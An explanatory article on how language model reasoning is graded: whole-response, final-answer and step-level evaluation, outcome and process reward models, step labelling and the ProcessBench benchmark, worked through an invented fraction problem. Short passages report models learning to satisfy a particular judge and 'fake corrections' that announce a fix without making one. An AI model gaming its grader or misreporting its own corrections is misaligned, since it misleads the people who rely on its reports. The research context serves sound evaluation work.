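# Judging the whole answer or judging its parts: two levels of evaluating language model reasoning

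## What a model writes when it reasons, and why it is graded

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it. A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to work through a problem in writing before it answers. When asked to solve an equation, for example, it writes several lines of algebra and then a number. Someone who wants to know whether the model did well can judge all of that text together or judge only a part of it, such as one line of the algebra or the final number. These judgements often agree, but the same response can pass at one level and fail at the other, and a developer who trains on the wrong verdict may reinforce faulty reasoning.

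### The parts of a response

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) represents a response as a sequence of steps, y = (y₁, …, yₙ), and takes the answer from the last one. In its example, a customer buys three pairs of shoes at $40 a pair and two shirts at $20 each, with a 10% discount. The model's complete response is six sentences long. In the first five, the model works out the cost of the shoes, the cost of the shirts, the sum, the discount and the reduced price. In the sixth, it states the final answer, which is just the figure $144.

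The boundary between steps is a convention. Xiao and Zhu count each sentence as a step here, but mention that the text could also be split at each mathematical operation. Other researchers count lines or paragraphs, and for an agent (a model that acts through tools, for instance by editing files) a step is usually one action. Two graders who split the same text differently can therefore report different numbers of wrong steps even if they agree about the mathematics.

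Models write out steps because it helps them solve problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a small model on school mathematics with worked solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to give the answer directly, it solved 5.2%. Current models write much more. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, tells its customers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) of reasoning per problem.

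Customers mostly cannot read the model's reasoning. OpenAI charges for the reasoning tokens but does not show them. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes a similar arrangement in which the reasoning comes in separate blocks before the reply, and the customer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty block. One example on that page asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary lists three divisions and the result, 21, and then the visible reply begins explaining the method again. So there can be two sets of steps, the hidden reasoning and a tidier explanation in the reply. An outsider can grade only the explanation and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. The developer can grade both, as can anyone who runs an openly available model on their own machines.

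The word "trace" also has two usages. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, include the last step, which states the final answer, in the reasoning trace. In the format Xiao and Zhu describe, a pair of markers encloses the working, and the trace ends before the conclusion. A grader who approves "the trace" has therefore checked the final answer only in the first usage.

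Xiao and Zhu caution that a model's written steps may not record how it reached its answer. The network may compute the answer internally before the model has written much, and a model may write nonsense and still answer correctly. Grading a step therefore evaluates the text without establishing that the model used the reasoning it describes.

### One problem, three responses

One problem shows how the judgements can differ. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. What is the numerator?

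The problem comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), where it illustrates the screen on which people marked a model's solutions line by line. The answer is 14, because the denominator is then 3 × 14 − 7 = 35, and 14/35 is 2/5. Response A below condenses the sound solution on that screen and finishes it. Responses B and C are invented variations. In all three, x stands for the numerator.

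| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 |
| Step 2 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 6x + 14 | 5x = 6x − 14 |
| Step 3, with the final answer | x = 14 | x = 14 | x = 4 |

Response A is correct throughout. Multiplying out step 1 gives 5x = 2(3x − 7), which is 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14.

Response B has a plus sign in step 2 where there should be a minus. Solving that line correctly gives x = −14, but a second sign error in step 3 cancels the first, so the response still arrives at 14. Researchers call a response that reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning a false positive.

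Response C is fine until the very end. Its second line implies 14, and then it writes 4.

A grader who checks only the final number against the answer key passes A and B and rejects C, which ranks B above C. A grader who reads line by line also passes A, but stops at step 2 of B and finds no error in C until step 3, its last line. B contains two errors and reaches the right number by luck, while C contains a single slip.

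### What people do with a grade

The simplest use of grading is measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, usually with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. Anthropic's engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, argues that a team without such tests learns that a change has made its product worse only when users complain, and faces weeks of testing whenever a stronger model comes out. One run is rarely enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time. Whether the 75% or the 42% matters depends on whether the user can try again.

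Grades can also be used to select an answer at inference, while the model is in use. The model writes several complete responses to one question, a grader scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This is usually called best-of-N, where N is the number of responses; Cobbe and colleagues used 100. The grader can also compare several candidates for the next step before a response is complete, and the model continues from the best one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports experiments of both sorts with one grading method, which picks among whole solutions to coding and mathematics problems and, on agent tasks, among up to nine candidate actions at each step.

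Selection has a difficulty that measurement on a benchmark usually lacks. Nobody has the answer key. A user who already knew that the numerator was 14 would hardly be asking, so the grader has to work from the question and the response alone. (Code is a partial exception, because a programmer may have written tests before anyone has written the program.)

The remaining use of grading is training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, as its example. The model's developers graded programming answers by running test cases, and needed no learned grader for problems whose answers a program can check. A team that later reproduced the work gave one reward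 for the right answer and another for the right format. A version of DeepSeek's model trained only on such rules tended to mix languages, so the developers added further stages of training to fix this. A gap in a training reward changes the model itself, whereas a gap in a benchmark's scoring misleads people who read the results.

Grades can also enter training indirectly, as labels from which a second model learns to grade. Lightman and colleagues trained graders this way, but deliberately did not use them to improve the model that wrote the solutions through reinforcement learning. "Training on steps" can refer to training either model, so it helps to check which one is meant.

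### Who or what does the grading

The cheapest grader is a short program that compares the final answer with a reference. All the answers in the school problems that Uesato and colleagues used are whole numbers, so matching strings of characters was enough, but often it is not. As Xiao and Zhu point out, a strict match rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2", so researchers first convert answers to a standard form. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and for programming problems it runs the model's program against the tests that come with each problem. Programs can also judge single steps if the model writes them as code or in a formal language that a proof checker accepts. Anthropic considers such graders fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form.

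People can grade nearly anything, including a step in ordinary prose. Uesato and colleagues' annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. Lightman and colleagues' annotators labelled each line positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were acceptable but ambiguous or unhelpful. They first had to pass a 30-question screening test by agreeing with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Even in school and competition mathematics, then, whether a line counts as a mistake is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic treats human grading as the standard for calibrating automatic grading, but notes that it is expensive and slow.

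A language model can also do the grading from written instructions alone, an approach called "LLM-as-a-judge". The developer's prompt determines what the judge can evaluate. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* gives the judge the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and has it reply yes or no. The reasoning is deliberately withheld so that it cannot bias the verdict. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) uses two prompts. One supplies only the final answer and asks whether it is correct. The other supplies only the reasoning, without the answer, and asks whether it is sufficient to support a correct one. Both forbid the judge to solve the problem itself, and neither includes an answer key. If the judge grades correctly, response C fails under the first prompt and passes under the second, which leaves out the stray 4. Response B passes under the first and fails under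 the second.

Finally, trained reward models are language models that have learned from many graded examples to output a score. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier takes a problem and a candidate solution and returns the probability that the solution is correct. Outcome reward models (ORMs) learn from labels about how the whole attempt turned out, while process reward models (PRMs) score each step. *AgentV-RL* (2026) lists ORMs, PRMs and prompted judges as the common types of automatic grader for written solutions. A reward model needs no answer key after training, which makes it suitable for selection. However, Xiao and Zhu warn that a neural network used as a grader can make logical mistakes of its own.

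*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses the same graders to compute rewards in training and to check answers afterwards. This is fairly harmless when the grader compares answers exactly against an answer key. It is riskier when the grader is a language model, because a model trained with it may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls the result a circular test and proposes measuring with an unrelated judge, a sample that humans have graded, or something a program can verify.

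### Where the question comes from

The subject's vocabulary comes from three papers, all now out of date as accounts of what models can do. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, and trained verifiers to rank solutions using only labels for whether the final answer was right. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used the same problems for the first comprehensive comparison between feedback on the final result and feedback on the individual steps. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published a larger comparison on harder, competition-style problems, using a stronger model and far more human labels, and released about 800,000 of those step labels.

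Researchers use the terms "outcome" and "process" inconsistently. Xiao and Zhu write that an outcome reward model evaluates only the final answer, while *AgentV-RL* describes the same type of grader as scoring entire solutions. These descriptions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish what a grader reads from where its training labels came from, which the two terms do not reliably do. A grader that is good at telling right answers from wrong ones also may not be good at finding the faulty step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* treats these abilities as different properties and asks researchers to report both.

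Whether response B is good depends on what it is used for. It gets full marks on a benchmark that checks only the number, and it does no harm to a user who wanted only the number. But it does harm a student who copies out the method, and a training run that rewards B makes its faulty algebra more likely to recur. An evaluator therefore has to choose which judgement to make, of which part of the response, and for which use.

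## Three things a grader can judge: the complete response, the final answer, a single step

Let q stand for the question and y = (y₁, …, yₙ) for the complete response, whose last step yₙ states the final answer a. Each judgement is then a function from what the grader sees to a verdict:

- response-level evaluation, R(q, y): one verdict on everything the model wrote
- the final-answer check, F(a, k): right or wrong, where k is the reference answer from the key
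- step-level evaluation, S(q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; yₜ): a verdict on step yₜ, given the prefix, which is the question and the steps before yₜ

A verdict may be a yes or no, a probability or a written criticism. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) define the response-level and step-level functions in much the same way. They add that a response-level score may represent the correctness of the final answer, human preference or some other quality, so the form of the function alone does not show what the score measures.

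A step-level grader needs the prefix because the same step can be right in one response and wrong in another. Responses A and B to the fraction problem both end with the line x = 14, which follows from the line before it in A but not in B.

| What the grader judges | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response | pass | fail | fail |
| Final answer, against the key (14) | pass | pass | fail |
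| Step 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| Step 2 | pass | fail | pass |
| Step 3 | pass | fail | fail |

The row for the complete response uses a strict standard, under which a response fails if any step is bad. A lenient grader might give C most of the marks, as many schoolteachers would. Anyone who reports a response-level score therefore has to state the standard used.

The step-level function also leaves out whatever comes after the step. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* that a judge who can see how the solution turned out is biased by hindsight. They had language models judge steps with the whole solution in view, and then with only the question and the preceding steps. On school problems, hiding the later steps raised one small model's agreement with human labels of correctness from 63% to 90%. For the much stronger GPT-4o, agreement rose only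 from 90% to 93%. On qualities other than correctness, the gains were smaller, and agreement sometimes fell.

Hindsight may be only part of the explanation, because a judge that takes one step at a time also gives each step more attention. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) controlled for the amount of computation. When one judge model read whole solutions eight times and took a majority vote on where the first error was, its accuracy score (F1) was 76.8 out of 100. Judging each step separately used about the same amount of computation and scored 79.3. But the separate judgements also used only the prefix, so neither experiment separates the benefit of closer attention from the benefit of not knowing the ending.

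### Why the final-answer check judges a part

Papers often present a check of the final answer as an evaluation of the whole solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to training by reward, writes the "outcome reward" as a function of the question and the complete output, although the sentence before the formula says it evaluates the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) is more precise, describing an outcome reward as a single number for the full sequence of steps and noting that this number typically depends only on whether the final answer is correct when a program can check answers.

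Such a reward stays the same if we keep the final answer and replace everything before it with B's faulty algebra, or even with unrelated text. It is therefore a judgement of the last step, even if the developer records it against the whole response. Xiao and Zhu likewise describe verifying only the final step as a simpler alternative to examining the entire reasoning path.

The check still differs from a step-level evaluation of that last step because it compares the line with an answer key, whereas a step-level grader judges whether the line follows from the prefix. B's last line passes the check but fails the step-level evaluation. The opposite happens if a model writes B's first two lines and then solves the second one correctly, getting x = −14 (Response D). That last line follows from the line before it but doesn't match the answer key.

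The distinction between judging the complete response and judging the final answer is less clear for learned graders, because they have no answer key to consult. Descriptions of the outcome reward model (ORM) therefore differ. Liu and colleagues say it evaluates the whole response, while Xiao and Zhu say it evaluates only the final answer. Each description is partly right. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, the outcome evaluator takes the question and the complete response as input, and its stated objective is to determine whether the final answer is correct. Such a grader uses the reasoning as evidence for that judgment.

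A verifier trained on labels that record only whether the final answer is right can still reject a response that those labels would mark correct. Cobbe and colleagues show an example in which the final answer is right but the explanation contains faulty reasoning, and their verifier gives the response a low score. They describe the low score as correct, although it is a mistake according to the labels they used to train the verifier.

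### What receives the score, and where the label came from

The words "outcome" and "process" tend to obscure the differences between three decisions that a developer can make separately: which unit of text to score, what the training labels record, and how to use the score.

Cobbe and colleagues trained two verifiers on the same labels, which recorded only whether a solution reached the right answer. One verifier gave a single score at the end of a solution, and the other gave a score after every token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up better, while the solution-level verifier soon began to overfit, or memorise its training examples. The researchers guessed that scoring every token pushes the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout and not just memorise correct answers. But the gap may be due more to overfitting than to the unit being scored, because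 the solution-level verifier reached a similar level when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

Uesato and colleagues applied the same labels at the ends of steps. For their ORM, every step in a response is labelled "correct" if the final answer matches the reference and "incorrect" otherwise. All three steps of Response B are therefore labelled correct, including the two with sign errors, and all three steps of Response C are labelled incorrect, including the two sound ones. For their process reward model (PRM), the label after each step records whether the steps so far are correct, so the labels are correct, incorrect, incorrect for B and correct, correct, incorrect for C. Once trained, both models output a score after every step, so the format of the output doesn't show which model produced it.

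The ORM rule makes more sense over many responses than over one, where it looks absurd. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 responses per problem, and a sound first line will appear in both successful and failed attempts. The model can learn from these mixed labels how often such a beginning leads to the right answer. That frequency is the value of the prefix, which is different from the correctness of the line.

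Lightman and colleagues did the reverse in a smaller-scale experiment, using a large PRM in place of human labellers. A step counted as incorrect if the PRM gave a negative label more than 20% probability, and a solution counted as correct only if none of its steps were incorrect. They trained one small ORM on these whole-solution labels and another, for comparison, on labels from final-answer checking. The answer check would label Response B correct, while the PRM would label it incorrect if it detected the sign error. Lightman and colleagues call both arrangements outcome supervision and concede that it is not clear which is the more appropriate version, though they prefer the PRM's labels.

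Put together, these cases fill all four combinations of unit and label:

| Grader | Unit that gets a score | What the training label records |
|---|---|---|
| Solution-level verifier | complete response | whether the final answer was right |
| Step-by-step ORM | each step | whether the final answer was right |
| ORM taught by a step checker | complete response | whether every step was right |
| PRM | each step | whether the steps so far were right |

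The distinction between whole and part concerns the middle column, and the one between outcome and process concerns the right column. The terms "outcome" and "process" are used loosely, though. Uesato and colleagues use "process-based supervision" to also include training a model to imitate solutions written by people, where no grader scores anything.

Researchers must also decide how to use the scores. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to make a prediction at every token, but used only the prediction at the last token to rank solutions. To rank complete solutions with their PRM, they multiplied its step scores. During training, Uesato and colleagues instead used a PRM to choose individual steps. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM picked one, and the model continued from there. A reader who knows only that a study used a PRM therefore can't tell whether it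 was used to choose between steps.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Judging a single step requires first dividing the response, a continuous stretch of text, into steps. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of published work starts a new step at every blank line. *Reasoning Jury* also requires the blank line to follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. It needs numbered steps because several models review the same long response, and each has to cite the step containing any defect it reports.

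Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that where a model puts line breaks depends heavily on its training examples, so splitting solutions at line breaks can produce large steps from one model and small ones from another. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by training their solution-writing model to put each step on a new line. This training was not meant to teach the model mathematics.

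Some text, such as code, can't be usefully split into steps at blank lines. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* has a language model insert a marker between steps instead. *Reasoning Jury* rejects this approach for long responses because the model may divide the same text differently on a second run and may change the wording as it copies. The segmentation prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires the pieces, joined in order, to reproduce the original exactly. A program can check this for changes in wording, but the model may still divide the text differently on another run.

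Another approach divides the response where the model that wrote it was uncertain. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) cuts near tokens where the model's prediction was spread over many possibilities, on the view that these tokens often mark decisions. It keeps the cuts at sentence boundaries and a minimum distance apart. Liu and colleagues also list methods that merge neighbouring steps, and one that assigns a value to every token instead of using steps.

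How a response is divided into steps can change the verdict. Divided into three steps, Response B has one good step and two bad ones. If steps 2 and 3 are merged into "5x = 6x + 14, so x = 14", it has one good step and one bad one. A careless grader might even find no bad steps, by checking only whether x = 14 follows from step 1, which it does. Errors can cancel within a large step just as they can within a whole response.

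Splitting a response into very small steps also causes problems. If a break falls in the middle of 5x = 6x − 14, the first piece reads 5x = 6x, which is false here. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes PRMs that penalise valid partial steps for this reason, and finds the mismatch especially acute in code. It says the field lacks a principled way to decide where a logical thought begins and ends, and proposes that models learn these boundaries or that graders score units of several sizes at once. Until the field has such a method, a figure such as "90% of steps correct" means little without the rule used to divide the steps. The location of the first error in the text is more reliable to report, because it doesn't change when the steps are renumbered.

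### What makes a step good

So far, "pass" has meant "free of error." Lee and Hockenmaier reviewed the many criteria in use and sorted them into four groups. The failing examples below are invented for the fraction problem.

| Criterion | What the grader asks | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does it agree with the question and any documents supplied? | "The denominator is 7 more than 3 times the numerator." |
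| Validity | Is it free of errors, given the steps before it? | 5x = 6x + 14, after a correct step 1 |
| Coherence | Have earlier steps supplied what it relies on? | "Now divide by m," when no m has appeared |
| Utility | Does it help to reach the correct answer? | 15x = 18x − 42, after 5x = 6x − 14 |

The same false statement can fail different criteria depending on where the fact that contradicts it appears. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step claiming that Einstein died in 1965. If the question includes the true date, 1955, the claim is ungrounded. If earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the claim is invalid, because those steps imply 1955. A step can also fail several criteria at once.

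Some researchers require that a valid step follow from earlier ones, while others require only that it not contradict them. An unsupported remark that contradicts nothing is therefore valid only under the weaker definition. Coherence is more subjective than validity. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a statement that a part of something is present in that thing, which one group of annotators marked as a necessary step and another as unnecessary. Utility can mean whether the step lies on a known route to the solution or how likely the model is to succeed from there.

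Do and colleagues use two criteria besides correctness: relevance and coherence. A relevant step is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution, which combines groundedness with utility. A coherent step follows logically from the preceding ones, which is close to what Lee and Hockenmaier call validity. Because the two papers use "coherence" differently, their coherence scores should not be compared.

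Six mathematics teaching experts labelled each step of solutions to school and competition problems. A solution counts as relevant or coherent only if all its steps do, and whether the final answer is right was scored separately. Among the school solutions with at least one incorrect step, those that were relevant and coherent throughout reached the right final answer 52% of the time, against 24% for the others. This suggests that relevance and coherence capture something that correctness misses. But only about 50 of the 100 school solutions contained an incorrect step, so the comparison is small, and it does not show that relevance or coherence caused the right answers.

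Outside mathematics, a single step often contains a small argument of its own. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) labels a step's premise and conclusion separately. A premise may rest on a misreading of its source, contain an invented fact or be irrelevant, and a conclusion may be labeled "correct, from false premises". This last fault is the same as Response B's, but within one step, and a grader who looks only at the conclusion will miss it.

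### Awkward cases

If the model's complete response is "14", it has only one step, and that step's prefix is just the question. The response-level and step-level graders therefore receive the same input. By Lee and Hockenmaier's criteria, the step is valid because 14 follows from the question, but incoherent because the steps leading to it are missing. Whether missing reasoning is a fault depends on the purpose, as it did with Response B's faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues observe that in teaching, an answer without an explanation may confuse more than it explains.

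Labelling schemes differ in how they treat a valid step that makes no progress, such as multiplying both sides of 5x = 6x − 14 by 3. Under Lightman and colleagues' instructions, this step is neutral, because a positive label requires progress towards the solution. In an early phase of their project, labellers marked several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly selected positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Some solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that were individually reasonable but made very little progress. Uesato and colleagues' annotators looked for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo before it could reach the correct solution. They would accept the multiplication, because it is correct and doesn't need to be undone.

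Some true steps have to be undone. In the Game of 24, which Lee and Hockenmaier use as an example, the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, a solution is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. Opening with 4 + 5 = 9 is a valid step because the arithmetic is correct, but it has no utility and is a major mistake, because the remaining 6, 7 and 9 cannot make 24.

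Reasoning models often notice their own errors, which raises the question of what a repaired error is worth. Response E is a variation in which the model catches B's sign error:

| Step of Response E | If everything after an error counts as wrong | If labelling stops at the first error | If corrections count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. 5x = 6x + 14 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
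| 3. "That sign is wrong: 5x = 6x − 14" | incorrect | no label | correct |
| 4. x = 14 | incorrect | no label | correct |

Uesato and colleagues labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, even a step that corrected the mistake. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first incorrect step. They did this to keep labelling costs down and to compare process supervision fairly with outcome supervision, since process labels would then add only the location of the first mistake. Either rule suits a model that rarely recovers from its mistakes. For models that do recover, *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes the rule in the last column, under which a step that builds on an error is incorrect, but a step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach is correct.

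All these rules mark step 2 as incorrect. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explicitly instructs a labelling model to mark a step incorrect if later text has to fix a fundamental flaw in it, even if the response ends well. It deliberately shows the labelling model the later steps as evidence about the earlier one, which is the opposite of Do and colleagues' policy. Hindsight is still a danger, but a model's later remark that a sign is wrong can be a useful clue.

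The complete response is harder to grade. If a response is correct only when every step is correct, E fails. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) starts from that principle and extends it to responses that backtrack. It treats the reasoning as a graph in which each statement is linked to the statements it follows from, and lets the model delete or replace statements as it goes. The grader judges only the derivation that remains. E's derivation contains an error after step 2 but none after step 3, so E passes. A user who wants a sound argument for the answer would probably agree with that grade, though a developer who wants shorter responses might still object to the detour.

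Models sometimes announce a correction without making one. *FoE* (2026) sorts what happens after an error into true correction, refusal to correct and "fake correction". When models wrote further solutions after their first, refusals and fake corrections replaced true corrections as the dominant behaviour. A grader therefore has to check the new line, not just the words that introduce it. The final-answer check also needs a rule for which answer to grade. The *Apriel-Reasoner* prompt warns that models frequently state an answer and then continue checking, so a check that takes the first number may grade an answer the model later withdrew.

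Response D makes an error in its second line, 5x = 6x + 14, and never corrects it. Its third line, x = −14, follows from the second but is wrong. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls the fault in the second line a native error and the fault in the third an accumulation error, meaning a step that is valid in itself but rests on something wrong. Response B has two native errors, because its third line does not follow from its second. A grader who asks only whether each line follows from the one before finds two good steps out of three in D, while a grader who asks whether everything so far is correct finds one. The native error label is more useful to someone repairing the solution, because redoing the algebra from line 2 also fixes line 3. Someone about to rely on x = −14 needs to know that it is wrong, even though it follows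 from line 2.

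## What a step's score means and how step scores combine

A PRM's step scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose step 2 of Response B, 5x = 6x + 14, gets 0.25. That score may be an estimate that the step is probably wrong, or that a model continuing from this line would still arrive at 14 a quarter of the time. Developers call both kinds of grader PRMs. Anyone setting a pass mark or combining step scores into one score for the response has to know which kind they have.

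### Correctness, value and advantage

The score of a step yₜ usually estimates one of these quantities:

- correctness, cₜ = P(yₜ is correct | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)
- value, Vₜ = P(the final answer is right | the policy continues from q, y₁, …, yₜ)
- advantage, Aₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

The policy is the model that writes the responses, and V₀ is its chance of success when it has only the question.

Correctness and value are different kinds of probability. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats the correctness of a step as a settled fact and its value as a forecast. A perfect grader of correctness would give only 0s and 1s, so a score of 0.6 reflects the grader's uncertainty. A perfect grader of value would still give scores in between, because the policy succeeds on some continuations and fails on others. Value also depends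 on the policy. A stronger model is more likely to correct B's sign error, so the line containing it has a higher value for that model, even though the line is equally wrong whichever model continues from it.

The table shows how the quantities differ from one another in Responses B and C. The values are invented for a policy that solves the fraction problem 80% of the time (V₀ = 0.80).

| Step | Correct? | Value | Advantage |
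|---|---|---|---|
| B1: x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | yes | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| B2: 5x = 6x + 14 | no | 0.25 | −0.65 |
| B3: x = 14 | no | 1.00 | +0.75 |
| C1: x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | yes | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| C2: 5x = 6x − 14 | yes | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| C3: x = 4 | no | 0.00 | −0.95 |

After the last step nothing is left to write, so the value equals the result of the final-answer check, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is why B3 has the largest advantage in the table even though it is an error. The advantages of a response's steps always add up to Vₙ − V₀, which is +0.20 for B and −0.80 for C.

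A developer can compute an advantage from a grader that scores prefixes. In one test, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) subtracts the score at the end of the previous step from the score at the end of the current one, then applies a threshold to the difference to decide whether the step is correct. With the values above, this method catches B2 and C3 but passes B3. Passing B3 doesn't matter for finding the first error in a response, since B2 comes earlier, but it does matter for deciding which steps to reward in training.

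### Where the labels come from

People who mark a response up to its first error produce correctness labels. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the right final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. They mostly selected solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, because the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

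Labels of this kind are expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a probability by repeated random sampling. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, started with about 500,000 problems with known answers and had their models write six to eight responses to each. They split each response into steps at the blank lines. From the end of each step, a model then wrote eight independent rollouts, or continuations to a final answer, and a program compared their answers with the known one. This method needs no human labeller, but an eight-step response can require 64 rollouts.

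The share of rollouts that succeed is an estimate of value. Developers can train on it directly, as a "soft" label, or convert it into a yes or no. Under Zhang and colleagues' "hard" label, a step is correct if at least one of the eight rollouts reaches the right answer. Both kinds of label can be wrong about correctness, and in both directions:

| | Step B2 (5x = 6x + 14) | A valid step on a very hard problem |
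|---|---|---|
| Is the step correct? | no | yes |
| Rollouts that reach the right answer | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Soft label | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hard label | correct | incorrect |

A rollout can get from B2 to 14 by correcting the wrong sign, or by making a second error that cancels the first, as B does. Checking the final answer doesn't distinguish the two. An example for the other column is the problem of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, from Lightman and colleagues' paper. Their model solved it in about 0.1% of attempts. An early step in one successful solution validly puts the whole expression over cos 100°. If the model's chance of success after that step is still around 0.1%, all eight rollouts will fail more than 99% of the time, and the step will be labeled "incorrect".

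If the value of a step is v, all eight rollouts fail with probability (1 − v)⁸, which is 43% for v = 0.1, 10% for v = 0.25 and 0.4% for v = 0.5. So when the policy succeeds from a valid step one time in ten, the hard label is wrong 43% of the time. For an invalid step with the same value, it is wrong 57% of the time. With 100 rollouts, at least one would almost certainly succeed, so the valid step would almost always be labeled correctly and the invalid step incorrectly. Sampling noise is only part of the problem, because even with unlimited rollouts, the soft label would measure the step's value rather than its correctness.

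Zhang and colleagues tried pass thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. Requiring three successes out of eight would fail B2, but a higher threshold also fails more of the valid steps on hard problems, and that harm apparently outweighs the benefit.

A prompted language model can also supply the labels. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct the problem and the numbered paragraphs of a solution. They instructed it to check each paragraph in turn, for instance by redoing the calculation, and to stop at the first error. These are correctness labels, like the human ones, but they contain the model's mistakes.

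She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, combined a judge with human labels. They had Llama-3.3-70B write up to four analyses of each step in Lightman and colleagues' data, and kept only those whose verdict matched the human label. They then trained a smaller model to write such an analysis before answering "yes" or "no" to whether the step is correct. To score a step, they sampled ten analyses from this model and averaged the probability of "yes". The score therefore estimates whether the step is correct, not how often rollouts from it succeed, though both are numbers between 0 and 1.

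### ProcessBench: finding the first error

To find out which labels produce a good judge of steps, researchers need steps whose correctness they already know. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, the grader has to name the first step that contains an error or report that there is none. One problem asks for an angle n between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Its first wrong step is to replace cos 208° with cos(180° − 208°), which omits the minus sign the identity requires.

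The problems come from four existing sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition problems), and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Because the models placed blank lines very differently, Zheng and colleagues removed all line breaks and had a language model divide the text into logically complete steps.

People with doctoral-level mathematical training then looked for the first error. Three of them read each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth could be added until three gave the same answer. If no three agreed, the researchers discarded the solution, which contributed to an overall discard rate of about 30%. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 48% of the flawed ones, compared with 80% of the sound ones. The hardest part of the benchmark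 is therefore missing some of the most debatable cases, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining labels may be inaccurate.

The score is a version of F1. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the grader locates the error at exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions that it passes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b). A grader that approves everything has a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. In practice, a is usually lower than b. One PRM located 29.8% of the errors in Omni-MATH and passed 86.1% of the sound solutions, which gives an F1 of 44.3, compared with an ordinary average of 58. The overall score is the mean of the F1 scores on the four sets.

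A PRM that outputs a number also needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. For PRMs without a natural cut-off, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part and used it for all four parts. These models' GSM8K scores are therefore slightly inflated, and a threshold that works for school problems may be wrong for olympiad problems.

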